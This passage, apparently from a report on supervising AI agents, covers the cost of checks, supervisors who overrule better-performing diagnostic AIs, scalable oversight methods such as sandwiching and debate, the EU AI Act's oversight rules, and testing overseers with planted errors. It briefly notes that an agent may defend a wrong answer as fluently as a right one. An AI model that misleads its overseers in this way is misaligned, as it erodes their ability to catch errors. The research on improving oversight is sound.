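If she samples payments from the ledger, she can find ones that never left the bank, but she has to sample from the bank's records to find payments missing from the ledger. A random sample, like the review of a tenth of a nurse practitioner's charts, will probably miss a few isolated errors, so she should separately check the payments most likely to cause serious harm, such as large ones and those to new suppliers.

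### Whether a check is worth its cost

A supervisor can't run every check she can think of, so she needs to decide which ones are worth running. The average saving from a check is the agent's error rate, multiplied by the share of errors the check catches, multiplied by the loss that catching an error prevents. The check is worth running if this saving exceeds its cost.

Suppose 5 per cent of an agent's briefs contain a serious error, and each error costs the firm $20,000 if nobody finds it. Checking a brief costs $150 of a lawyer's time and finds 40 per cent of these errors. On average, 100 briefs contain five errors, and checking them all finds two. The firm spends $15,000 on checking and avoids $40,000 in losses, a net saving of $250 per brief.

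At this cost and detection rate, the check is worth doing if the agent makes a serious error in more than about 1.9 per cent of its briefs. The table gives the result for other numbers.

| Situation | Error rate | Detection rate | Loss per error | Average saving | Cost of check | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 40% | $20,000 | $400 | $150 | $250 |
| Generic rereading | 5% | 5% | $20,000 | $50 | $150 | −$100 |
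| More thorough check | 5% | 80% | $20,000 | $800 | $300 | $500 |
| More accurate agent | 1% | 40% | $20,000 | $80 | $150 | −$70 |
| More accurate agent, higher stakes | 1% | 40% | $200,000 | $800 | $150 | $650 |

The detection rate is usually the hardest number to estimate. A lawyer who is sure she finds most errors might estimate her rate at 90 per cent, but the programmers, who were also sure, resolved 39 per cent.

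False alarms reduce the benefit of review. If the lawyer wrongly sends back 10 per cent of the sound briefs and each costs $500 to rework, the average cost is 0.95 × 0.10 × $500 = $47.50 per brief, and the net benefit in the original example falls to about $200. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) presents an equivalent rule that uses the error rate remaining after review. In the original example, review lowers that rate from 5 to 3 per cent, which is worth the same $400.

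A second check may add less than it seems to. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which concerns doctors and AI models, argues that a second reader improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. If two checks each find 40 per cent of errors independently, together they find 64 per cent, and the second saves another $240 in the original example. The second saves nothing if both find the same 40 per cent.

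Supervisors also have to decide when to stop checking. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models this decision by assuming that an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if it gets through. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error exceeds 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85 per cent. The supervisor should check for about 12 minutes if the agent's error rate is 10 per cent, and for about nine if it is 5 per cent. Either way, errors get through in about 0.85 per cent of drafts. In this model, a better agent makes the work faster but not more accurate, until the agent's own error rate falls below 0.85 per cent and checking is no longer worthwhile.

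Trusting the agent too much can look like efficiency. In Lijo's example, a supervisor who believes that an agent with a 10 per cent error rate is ten times more accurate than it is appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but she loses 33.5 minutes once the time lost to extra errors is included. If she underestimates the agent's accuracy tenfold, she loses only seven minutes. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that the AI drafting its briefs made only a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none. It is not known whether people would react as sharply.

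In the model, more time always finds more errors, but this is true only if the supervisor has a diagnostic check. Rerunning the supplied billing example for an hour would not have revealed the missing refunds. When such a check exists, making it cheaper can be worth more than making the agent slightly more accurate. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that whether AI is worth using in a regulated firm depends more on the cost of checking than on how often errors occur. An agent that copies dates from contracts may be worth using even if a person checks every date, because comparing a date with the page takes seconds. Checking an agent's advice on whether to settle a lawsuit may take nearly as long as forming an opinion without it.

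### Rare catastrophic errors

The calculation becomes much less reliable when an error is very unlikely but would be disastrous. Suppose that each time an agent prepares a company's payments, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending $5 million to a fraudster. A check that costs $150 and finds 40 per cent of such errors saves $200 on average, so it seems barely worth doing.

However, nobody is likely to know that the chance is 1 in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule from the doctor's trial, it would take about 30,000 results without an error to be confident that the chance is that low, or almost two years of work at her practice. If the payment agent's true error rate is 1 in 1,000, the same check saves $2,000 each time.

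Averages also don't show what a loss would do to the company. If the agent runs 250 times a year, the company has about a 2.5 per cent chance each year of losing $5 million. Checking every run costs $37,500 a year and reduces that chance to about 1.5 per cent. A large bank could reasonably decide by comparing averages, but a company that the loss would bankrupt has reason to pay more for checking than it saves on average, as people do when they buy insurance.

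The supervisor must also count losses that fall on other people. A small law firm with $1 million in assets and insurance can't lose more than that, even if its mistake costs a client $5 million. If the firm counts only its own loss, it will check too little. A dollar figure may be the wrong measure for a patient's death. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a maximum tolerable rate for each critical kind of error, which the system must stay within before anyone weighs costs. A hospital could set such a limit for tenfold overdoses, so that good performance on everything else could not make up for exceeding it.

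A general check would still miss 60 per cent of the catastrophic errors. A check for one particular error may be cheaper and better. If phoning a supplier about changed bank details costs $10 and prevents 95 per cent of the fraudulent payments, it saves $475 on average.

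## Supervising an agent that is better at the task

These calculations assume that a false alarm only wastes the time someone spends redoing sound work. It can do more harm than that, because a supervisor who rejects a right answer may replace it with a wrong one. Suppose a patient complains of tiredness and aching joints, and an agent proposes a blood test for iron overload. The doctor has seen that disease only twice in her career, so she crosses out the test. If the patient does have the disease, the doctor has delayed the diagnosis, and she is as responsible for that as she would be for missing an agent's mistake.

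Whether a supervisor's corrections help overall depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose she flags 60 per cent of its wrong answers and repairs 70 per cent of those, but also flags 10 per cent of its right answers and spoils 30 per cent of those. If the agent is right in a share *a* of cases, her corrections change the share of right answers by 0.42 × (1 − *a*) − 0.03 × *a*. They help when *a* is below about 93 per cent and do harm when it is above.

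| Agent is right in | Wrong answers she repairs, per 10,000 cases | Right answers she spoils | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,260 | 210 | +1,050 |
| 90% | 420 | 270 | +150 |
| 95% | 210 | 285 | −75 |
| 99% | 42 | 297 | −255 |

The doctor is equally skilled in every row. In practice, she might do worse than the table shows with a very good agent, since its few errors are probably hard to spot. But the table counts every answer equally, and catching one tenfold overdose could be worth spoiling many minor recommendations.

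### Physicians reviewing an AI's consultations

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google tested this kind of supervision with a version of AMIE, their conversational system for diagnosis. AMIE interviews a patient by text but must not offer a diagnosis or treatment advice. A second AI agent screens each message for such advice before the patient sees it. AMIE then writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. The message is sent only if a physician approves it.

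Ten outpatient physicians helped design the review screen, which shows the full conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The note covers what the patient reported, any measurements or observations, the assessment and the plan. The physician can edit all of the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. In one case AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen, so it rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician could catch such an error by comparing the note with the conversation.

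In the experiment, actors played patients in 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. They played each scenario three times, once with AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians worked under the same ban on advice and wrote the same documents. Twenty physicians with more experience, all of whom had supervised colleagues, then reviewed the notes without knowing who or what had written them. Another 19 physicians judged the results.

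| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about the scenario's warning signs | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Ranked the correct diagnosis first (graded by an AI model) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Supervising physician approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Supervising physician's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
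| Raters approved of the overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40 per cent less physician time than a full consultation by text took in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' work, probably because AMIE wrote longer notes.

The edits were less successful. The supervising physician's edits improved the diagnosis in four of the 60 AMIE cases (6.7 per cent) and made it worse in 13 (21.7 per cent). There was often nothing to improve, because AMIE had already ranked the right diagnosis first. Still, if edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to four would happen only about 5 per cent of the time. Edits to the clinicians' diagnoses generally helped.

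Vedadi and colleagues suggest that some of this may be regression towards the mean. AMIE's diagnoses scored highly, perhaps partly by luck, so a second rating would tend to be lower whatever the physician did. In AMIE's treatment plans, the edits made the choice of tests worse but improved the follow-up arrangements.

Raters considered only half of the final decisions on AMIE's cases appropriate, compared with 40.0 and 28.3 per cent for the two groups of clinicians. In 43.3 per cent of AMIE's cases, they thought the physician had either made a harmful edit to the message or missed a necessary one. In the remaining 6.7 per cent, they thought the physician had too little information to decide. So even good drafts often needed changes, and physicians often failed to make the right ones.

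The researchers list several reasons for caution. The patients were actors, all the conversations were in text, and the 60 scenarios do not represent a real clinic's patients. The clinicians had no training in taking a history without giving advice, so the comparison probably underrates them. The supervising physicians were also untrained in their task, and said in interviews that they wanted more ways to contact the patient. They did not know which tests the imaginary clinic could offer. Some made edits for billing purposes or to help later colleagues, which the raters may not have valued. Many edits added advice about seeking urgent care, and the benefit of that advice is hard to score.

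The experiment is therefore good evidence that a capable physician can make good work worse, but much weaker evidence of how often she would do so in a clinic where she knows the patient.

### When people and AI models decide together

Researchers had noticed the problem before AMIE. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial in which access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' scores. The researchers also gave the same six cases to the model alone. Its median score was 92 per cent, compared with 76 for physicians who could consult it. The comparison favoured the model somewhat. The researchers had refined its instructions, whereas the physicians had to write their own, and it worked from tidy case summaries that someone else had prepared.

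A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI help did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* of 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the review in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Adding a person tended to help when she was better at the task than the AI, and often hurt when she was worse. One explanation is that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it.

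These experiments mostly used older systems that sorted items into categories, and their results varied so widely that the average poorly predicts the result for any particular job. The benefits of AI help are larger in newer studies with stronger models, but the model alone still often does best.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused Goh's cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with the physician's and pointed out where they disagreed. Physicians scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82 per cent when they gave their own first, and 75 per cent when they used only ordinary references. The AI alone scored 87 or 90 per cent (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly better than the physicians with its help. A better way of working together seems to have closed most of the gap between the physicians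 and the AI.

In a trial with GPT-5, a larger gap remained between participants using the model and the model alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. Participants without AI named the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2 per cent of cases, compared with 57.5 per cent for those with AI and 77.1 per cent for the model alone.

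In the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, there were 178 cases in which the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right, and the doctor accepted the correction in only 85 of them. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to include cases in which the model's suggestion was right, so this does not prove that the doctors could resist bad advice. But in this trial, doctors made far more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

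*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI did better than 78 per cent of them by one measure, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. The researchers called this "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias.

The gap also appears with rare diseases. In *RareLens* (2026), a specialised system handled 21.3 per cent of cases successfully from start to finish, compared with 10.0 per cent for physicians who used it and 0.8 per cent for physicians alone.

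But people and AI models working together can do better than either alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that such teams answered 81.7 per cent of quiz questions correctly, while the people alone got just over a third right and the best AI on each team got about three-quarters. Only 7.7 per cent of the teams' final answers matched neither AI's suggestion, so the people seem to have helped mostly by choosing between the AIs.

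| Study | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| *RareLens*, rare disease | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| *AI, Take the Wheel*, quiz questions | Just over a third | 81.7% | About three-quarters |

The scores measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In all five studies the AI gave advice and did not act by itself.

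Wrong suggestions may still mislead people. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a simulation in which 13 family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant raised their accuracy from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw the suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for physicians who never saw it. That difference could be due to chance. The 38.8 per cent figure suggests that physicians often get the same cases wrong as the AI does, so in those cases a physician is a poor safeguard even if she ignores the AI completely.

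### Judging answers beyond one's own knowledge

A supervisor may also have to judge work that she could not have done herself. Researchers call this problem "scalable oversight". Bowman, Hyun and colleagues studied it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) using sandwiching, a method Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task that an AI does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end.

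Bowman and colleagues simplified this by using questions with known answers instead of experts. One task consisted of specialised exam questions that participants mostly lacked the knowledge to answer. In the other, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words, which was not enough time to read it. Participants could ask a chatbot anything, but it often made mistakes.

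Without help, participants got 57 per cent of the exam questions and 49 per cent of the story questions right. With the chatbot, they improved by up to 36 percentage points and scored about 10 points higher than the chatbot did alone on both tasks. The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task because that person did better alone than the chatbot did, which would have defeated the purpose of the experiment.

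These nonexperts added something to the AI's work, unlike many of the physicians. A likely reason is that the 2022 model could recall many facts but was bad at putting them together. An attentive person could do that, but stronger models leave less for such a person to add.

Another approach is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Researchers hope that a false claim is easier to expose when an equally capable opponent attacks it. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it.

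Whether debate helps seems to depend on whether the judge can see the same evidence as the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier results. Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and debate helped both human and AI judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges, and on tasks where the judge could see as much as the debaters, debate was little better than having the judge answer directly and sometimes reduced accuracy. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that most of the positive findings come from experiments that hide material from the judge, and calls this an artificial barrier.

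The barrier between the supervisor and the text is less artificial for some supervisors than for others. A lawyer checking one citation can open the case and read it, so she may not need a debate. An auditor reviewing 200 leases can't read them all, so most of the text is in effect hidden from her. Two agents that quote clauses against each other in a debate might direct her to the important ones.

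Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 507 people who were not experts in the subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". Each person chose between two statements, then either read a debate or questioned a single AI adviser, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

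Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Questioning a single adviser, which argued for the wrong statement half the time, made people more confident but did not make them more accurate: they were right 51.3 per cent of the time before and 48.8 per cent after. When several people read the same debate and voted, with confident votes counting for more, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

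Guessing would give the right answer half the time, so 57.6 per cent is not impressive. With about 92 judges, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 67 per cent, and the difference between debate and the single adviser could also be due to chance. Confidence was somewhat informative. Across the debate conditions, judgments made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but only about a quarter of judgments were that confident.

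Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, but that fall was not statistically significant. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a second model will judge a debate well.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is much like a judge with a single adviser. In earlier experiments, human judges made many errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A good agent is right far more than half the time, so a supervisor who trusts it will usually do much better than those judges. But it may defend a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. The supervisor could ask another agent to argue the opposite case, then check the evidence each one cites. For example, if the first agent expects a retailer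 to leave a shop, the second could argue that it will stay.

Oversight may become less effective as agents improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 research that measured the success of oversight in four games. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between supervisor and system, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

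### Should the supervisor have the last word?

The usual way to supervise an agent that is better at the task is to have a person approve each decision, with the power to change it, because she answers for the result and may be the only one who can stop a disaster. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of supervision in a study where an AI called AMIE interviewed 100 real patients before their clinic appointments. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it for any of four reasons, including possible harm. None of the physicians had to, though they did clarify or correct a few points, such as when AMIE said that the date of a past operation was in the future. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 conversations without a stop are compatible with a need to stop as many as 3 per cent of them, so the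 result doesn't show that the physicians were unnecessary. Watching every conversation also took a lot of the physicians' time.

A supervisor can have the power to block an agent's plan without the power to rewrite it. The doctor who doubts the test for iron overload could hold the agent's plan while she asks the patient about family history or consults a colleague. Suppose this reduced the share of wrongly flagged answers that she changes from right to wrong from 30 to 10 per cent. Her corrections would then do more good than harm until the agent was right about 98 per cent of the time, instead of 93. Holding the plan causes delay, which matters more in an emergency than in a routine referral.

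A supervisor's disagreement is worth most when it rests on information the agent lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that the best arrangement between a person and an AI depends on how much their information overlaps and on whether the person mistakes shared evidence for independent evidence. If a doctor and an agent have read the same record, the doctor's disagreement adds little unless she is better at interpreting it. But if the patient has just told her that his brother died of liver disease, and the agent doesn't know this, she has a good reason to overrule it.

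The AMIE studies fit this idea fairly well. In the clinic, raters found no significant difference between AMIE's diagnoses and the physicians', but they considered the physicians' plans more practical and better value for money. Knowing the patient and the clinic helps with both. In the earlier experiment, the supervising physicians' edits improved follow-up arrangements but made the choice of tests worse.

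An agent may also lack the right guidelines. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested seven of Google's Gemini models on cases where American and international guidance differ. The models followed American guidance correctly 11.1 percentage points more often than international guidance. Giving them the matching international guidance raised their scores on the international cases by 18.9 points, while the wrong region's guidance made them worse. A doctor in Leeds might therefore help more by telling the agent which guideline applies than by rewriting its plan.

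A supervisor who knows a fact the agent lacks should probably share it but keep her conclusion to herself, because an agent that repeats her opinion as its own gives her false reassurance. Everett and colleagues told their AI to assess each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but saw signs that the answer influenced it anyway.

This approach has a serious gap because an agent can also overlook information it has. AMIE did this with the patient's abdominal pain, and a physician who corrected only for missing information would have left that error in place. She also needs to check the important facts against their source. And she may not know what the agent has read. The brother's death, for example, could already be in the record.

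The radiologist study led to a related proposal, in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. This saves far more work, but it depends on the AI being confident only when it is right.

*Judging the record instead of the case.* A clinic could also supervise the agent through its results instead of reviewing every case. Of the three approaches, only this one can show whether the supervisor's corrections help. If the clinic keeps both the agent's draft and the final version, experts can later compare them without knowing which is which. The physicians who edited AMIE's diagnoses could not have known that they had made 13 worse and four better.

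Brodeur and colleagues' study is a reasonable model for introducing an agent this way. They began with ten patients, paused to review every transcript, and set in advance the reasons for stopping a conversation. Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians examined the patient's record to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included it in 88 of 98 cases.

However, the right answer is often uncertain. Tests had confirmed only 46 of those 98 diagnoses, and the other 52 rested on a clinician's judgment. An agent can't score better than clinicians if their judgment is the standard. The system can also change during testing. The team switched AMIE to a faster model halfway through to reduce delays, so the 98 cases did not all test the same version.

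Automatic grading makes it easier to measure each new version. Bergamaschi and colleagues generated 3,200 test cases from medical guidance and had an AI model grade the answers. On 200 plans, its grade on a four-point scale matched the physicians' grade 89 per cent of the time. That may be good enough to compare two versions of an agent over thousands of cases, but not to decide whether one patient's plan is safe. The grader and the models it graded were all Gemini models, so it may share some of their mistakes.

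In the same study, nine primary care physicians wrote plans for the 200 cases and could revise them after seeing an AI's recommendation. The share of plans that fully followed the guidance rose from 50.5 to 70.0 per cent. The grade rose for 25.5 per cent of plans and fell for 3.0 per cent. But the choice of measure matters, because physicians often write brief notes and spread tests over several visits, and a grader looking for every recommended step will mark them down for this. A clinic that judged its doctors this way could end up ordering tests that patients don't need.

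An agent's good record doesn't help the person harmed by a rare error, and professional rules might not accept it as an excuse. A California lawyer can't file a brief unchecked, even if her agent's last thousand were sound. Small practices also rarely have enough cases to measure an agent's reliability precisely.

None of these studies compared the three approaches directly. Where an agent has proved better than its supervisor when both have the same information, the evidence favours letting her stop any serious or irreversible action, but change the content only when she has new information or finds a conflict with the source. If there are enough cases to measure, the results should then determine which kinds she still reviews. If there are too few, she will have to keep reviewing each one.

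An organisation that restricts a supervisor's corrections should also change what she answers for. If a hospital tells a doctor to stop overruling an agent's choice of tests because her changes do more harm than good, the hospital should take responsibility for the tests the agent gets wrong. Otherwise the doctor answers for choices she has been told not to change, which Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control.

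## Testing whether a person is fit to supervise

Before a clinic lets a doctor stop or change an agent's work, it needs some evidence that she can tell good work from bad. Her medical licence is only partial evidence, because the exams for it tested whether she could diagnose patients herself, not whether she could find a mistake in someone else's well-written diagnosis. The European Union's AI Act comes closer than most laws to requiring such evidence, because under it the people who oversee certain AI systems must be competent.

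### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them at work. A hospital or sole practitioner that buys an agent is a deployer.

Article 4 covers all AI systems. From February 2025 it required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, but need not "guarantee any specific level" of it in any individual. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The new wording took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

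Even the old wording did not require a test. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers on the original article, said employers did not have to measure what their staff knew and did not need a certificate. An internal record of training was enough. But the Commission warned that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

Articles 14 and 26 require more, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. A provider could do all this and a particular overseer could still miss most errors. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training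 and authority", as the European Commission's *Article 26* page puts it, and to give them the necessary support. The July amendments postponed both requirements, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that their wording did not change.

| Provision | Systems | Who must act | What it demands | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
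| Article 4 | All AI systems | Providers and deployers | Measures to support AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | High-risk systems | Providers | A design that people can oversee effectively | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 26(2) | High-risk systems | Deployers | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The same dates as Article 14 |

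Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* gives recruitment and critical infrastructure as examples of the listed uses, and medical devices as an example of the regulated products. Many agents that professionals use will fall outside both groups. A law firm's brief-writing agent is probably not high-risk, because the list covers AI that helps courts interpret the law, not AI that helps one side argue. A bookkeeping agent probably isn't either. A clinical agent may be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

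There are further exceptions. The Commission may limit Article 14 for products such as medical devices where other EU law already gives equivalent protection, although this power does not extend to Article 26. Systems already in use before the start dates generally escape both articles until their design changes significantly. (Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

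None of the three articles sets a pass mark. A hospital could read "necessary competence" as attendance at a one-day course or as a measured ability to find errors. The Commission has to publish guidelines on Article 14 and, since the July amendment, on Article 26. But *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft guidance issued in May covered only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the obligations would follow.

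*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains why a threshold is hard to write into law: nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough", and the effectiveness of oversight depends on the system, the person and the setting together. This is a good argument against a single number for every profession, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to decide whether a particular doctor may supervise a particular agent.

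### Questionnaires, exams and planted errors

An employer could assess a supervisor in three main ways.

| Test | Typical task | What it measures | Evidence that scores predict error catching |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy questionnaire | Rate the statement "I can tell when an AI's answer is unreliable" | Confidence, or general knowledge of AI | None for professionals supervising agents |
| Written exam | State what a court may consider on a motion to dismiss | Knowledge of the subject or the tool | Indirect |
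| Work with seeded errors | Review 80 of the agent's letters, some of them wrong | Ability to find errors in a sample of the work | Direct for the sample, less certain for everyday work |

An employer can cheaply give everybody the same questionnaire about AI, but a high score would be weak evidence that a doctor will notice a wrong dose. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 originally demanded. They cite a 2024 review by Lintner, which found that the validated questionnaires were designed for students and the general public, and that researchers had tested few of them beyond basic validity. The French pupils' ratings of their own familiarity with AI did not reliably predict how they used a chatbot. The Pakistani physicians who followed planted errors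 had all completed 20 hours of AI training.

Velasco and colleagues propose three levels of AI literacy: one for everybody in an organisation, one for people who use AI in their jobs, and one for those who operate or oversee high-risk systems. Only the last level would require a documented assessment of competence. They advise against introducing certificates yet, because without a validated measure a certificate would make untested courses look rigorous. Britain already offers a similar credential, a government-backed digital badge that people can show to employers after completing short courses on its AI Skills Hub.

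A written exam can test knowledge more directly relevant to supervision. A lawyer who doesn't know that courts generally decide a motion to dismiss on the complaint will not object when an agent relies on the client's notes. An exam could also test whether she knows if her agent can file documents by itself and which clients' folders it can open. Some evidence suggests that professional exams predict the quality of professional work. In 2014, Norcini and colleagues found that among foreign-trained doctors treating hospital patients in Pennsylvania, those with higher scores on part of the American licensing exam had lower death rates among their patients. But these doctors were treating their own patients, not checking a machine's work.

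Exam questions also give a lawyer hints that real work doesn't. If a question mentions facts outside the complaint, she knows that the source of the facts matters. Nobody points this out in a finished brief, so she could answer the question correctly and still approve a brief with that error. An exam is therefore better at excluding people than at qualifying them, since someone who doesn't know the rule will probably miss the error, as may some who do.

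In a test with seeded errors, the examiner takes real work by the agent, plants known mistakes in some of it, and mixes it with correct work, so the person being tested gets no hint about which items are wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes competence in overseers as training that includes "known-wrong cases". Researchers have used this method for years in experiments on automation bias, so employers would not have to invent it. It is much more expensive than a questionnaire because an expert has to write believable errors and confirm that the other items are correct.

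A supervisor can look more engaged than she is if her employer uses a cheaper measure of performance, such as how long she spends on each item or how often she questions the agent. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one user described long exchanges with an agent in which he mostly said "yes" or "no" or asked it to fix whatever hadn't worked, yet he would look like an active supervisor in a log of that conversation.

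### How airports test baggage screeners

Airports have used seeded errors in live work since around 2000. Software known as threat image projection occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener marks the bag as suspicious, the software shows her that the threat was artificial, and she examines the real bag as usual. If she lets it pass, the software shows her what she missed. This gives the airport a record of her performance on an ordinary shift and gives her practice at spotting objects she might otherwise not see for years.

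European aviation rules require people who operate X-ray equipment to pass a standardised test of image interpretation to qualify. They must requalify at least every three years, through both the image test and an evaluation of their performance at work.

Planted tests are easier to run in baggage screening than in an office. A screener sees hundreds of bags in a shift and decides on each in seconds, and everyone agrees on whether an image contains a gun. The artificial gun also disappears when the test ends, whereas an error planted in a patient's letter could reach the patient.

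Still, a medical practice could adapt the method. If the family doctor's agent drafts letters about 300 test results a week, a colleague could alter one letter in fifty, for example by calling a kidney result normal when it has risen sharply since the last test. The software would have to hold back each altered letter, even after the doctor signed it, and restore the original. The doctor would get six planted errors a week, which adds up to 20 in a little over three weeks and 80 in about three months. At the same rate, the tax adviser who prepares 40 returns a year would get less than one planted error a year, so she would need a separate test.

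Research on visual search gives another reason to plant errors in live work. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looked for tools among cluttered, overlapping objects, much as baggage screeners do. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later found a similar effect among newly trained airport screeners. Reading a letter differs from searching a picture, but the doctor may also look less hard, or doubt herself more, when errors are rare. A test in which many items are wrong could then overstate how well she catches errors at work.

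### A worked example

Suppose a hospital gives a doctor 80 letters drafted by an agent. Twenty contain a serious error and 60 are correct, and two experienced colleagues have agreed which are which. She has the same screen, access to patients' records and amount of time as at work, and she doesn't know how many letters are wrong. She scores a hit only if she identifies the error, because a vague feeling that something is off would not help her correct it.

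She flags 14 of the 20 wrong letters and six of the 60 correct ones, so her hit rate is 70 per cent and her false alarm rate is 10 per cent.

A colleague with a hit rate of 86 per cent and a false alarm rate of 24 per cent may be better than she is at recognising errors, or just quicker to flag anything doubtful. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d-prime (written *d′*). They assume that each letter gives the reader some impression of how likely it is to be wrong, and that she flags it if this impression exceeds a threshold. The impressions from correct letters form one bell curve and those from wrong letters form another, further along the scale. *d′* is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. If it is zero, she can't tell wrong letters from correct ones.

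To calculate it, convert each rate to its position on a standard bell curve, called *z*, and subtract:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate) = 0.52 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.8

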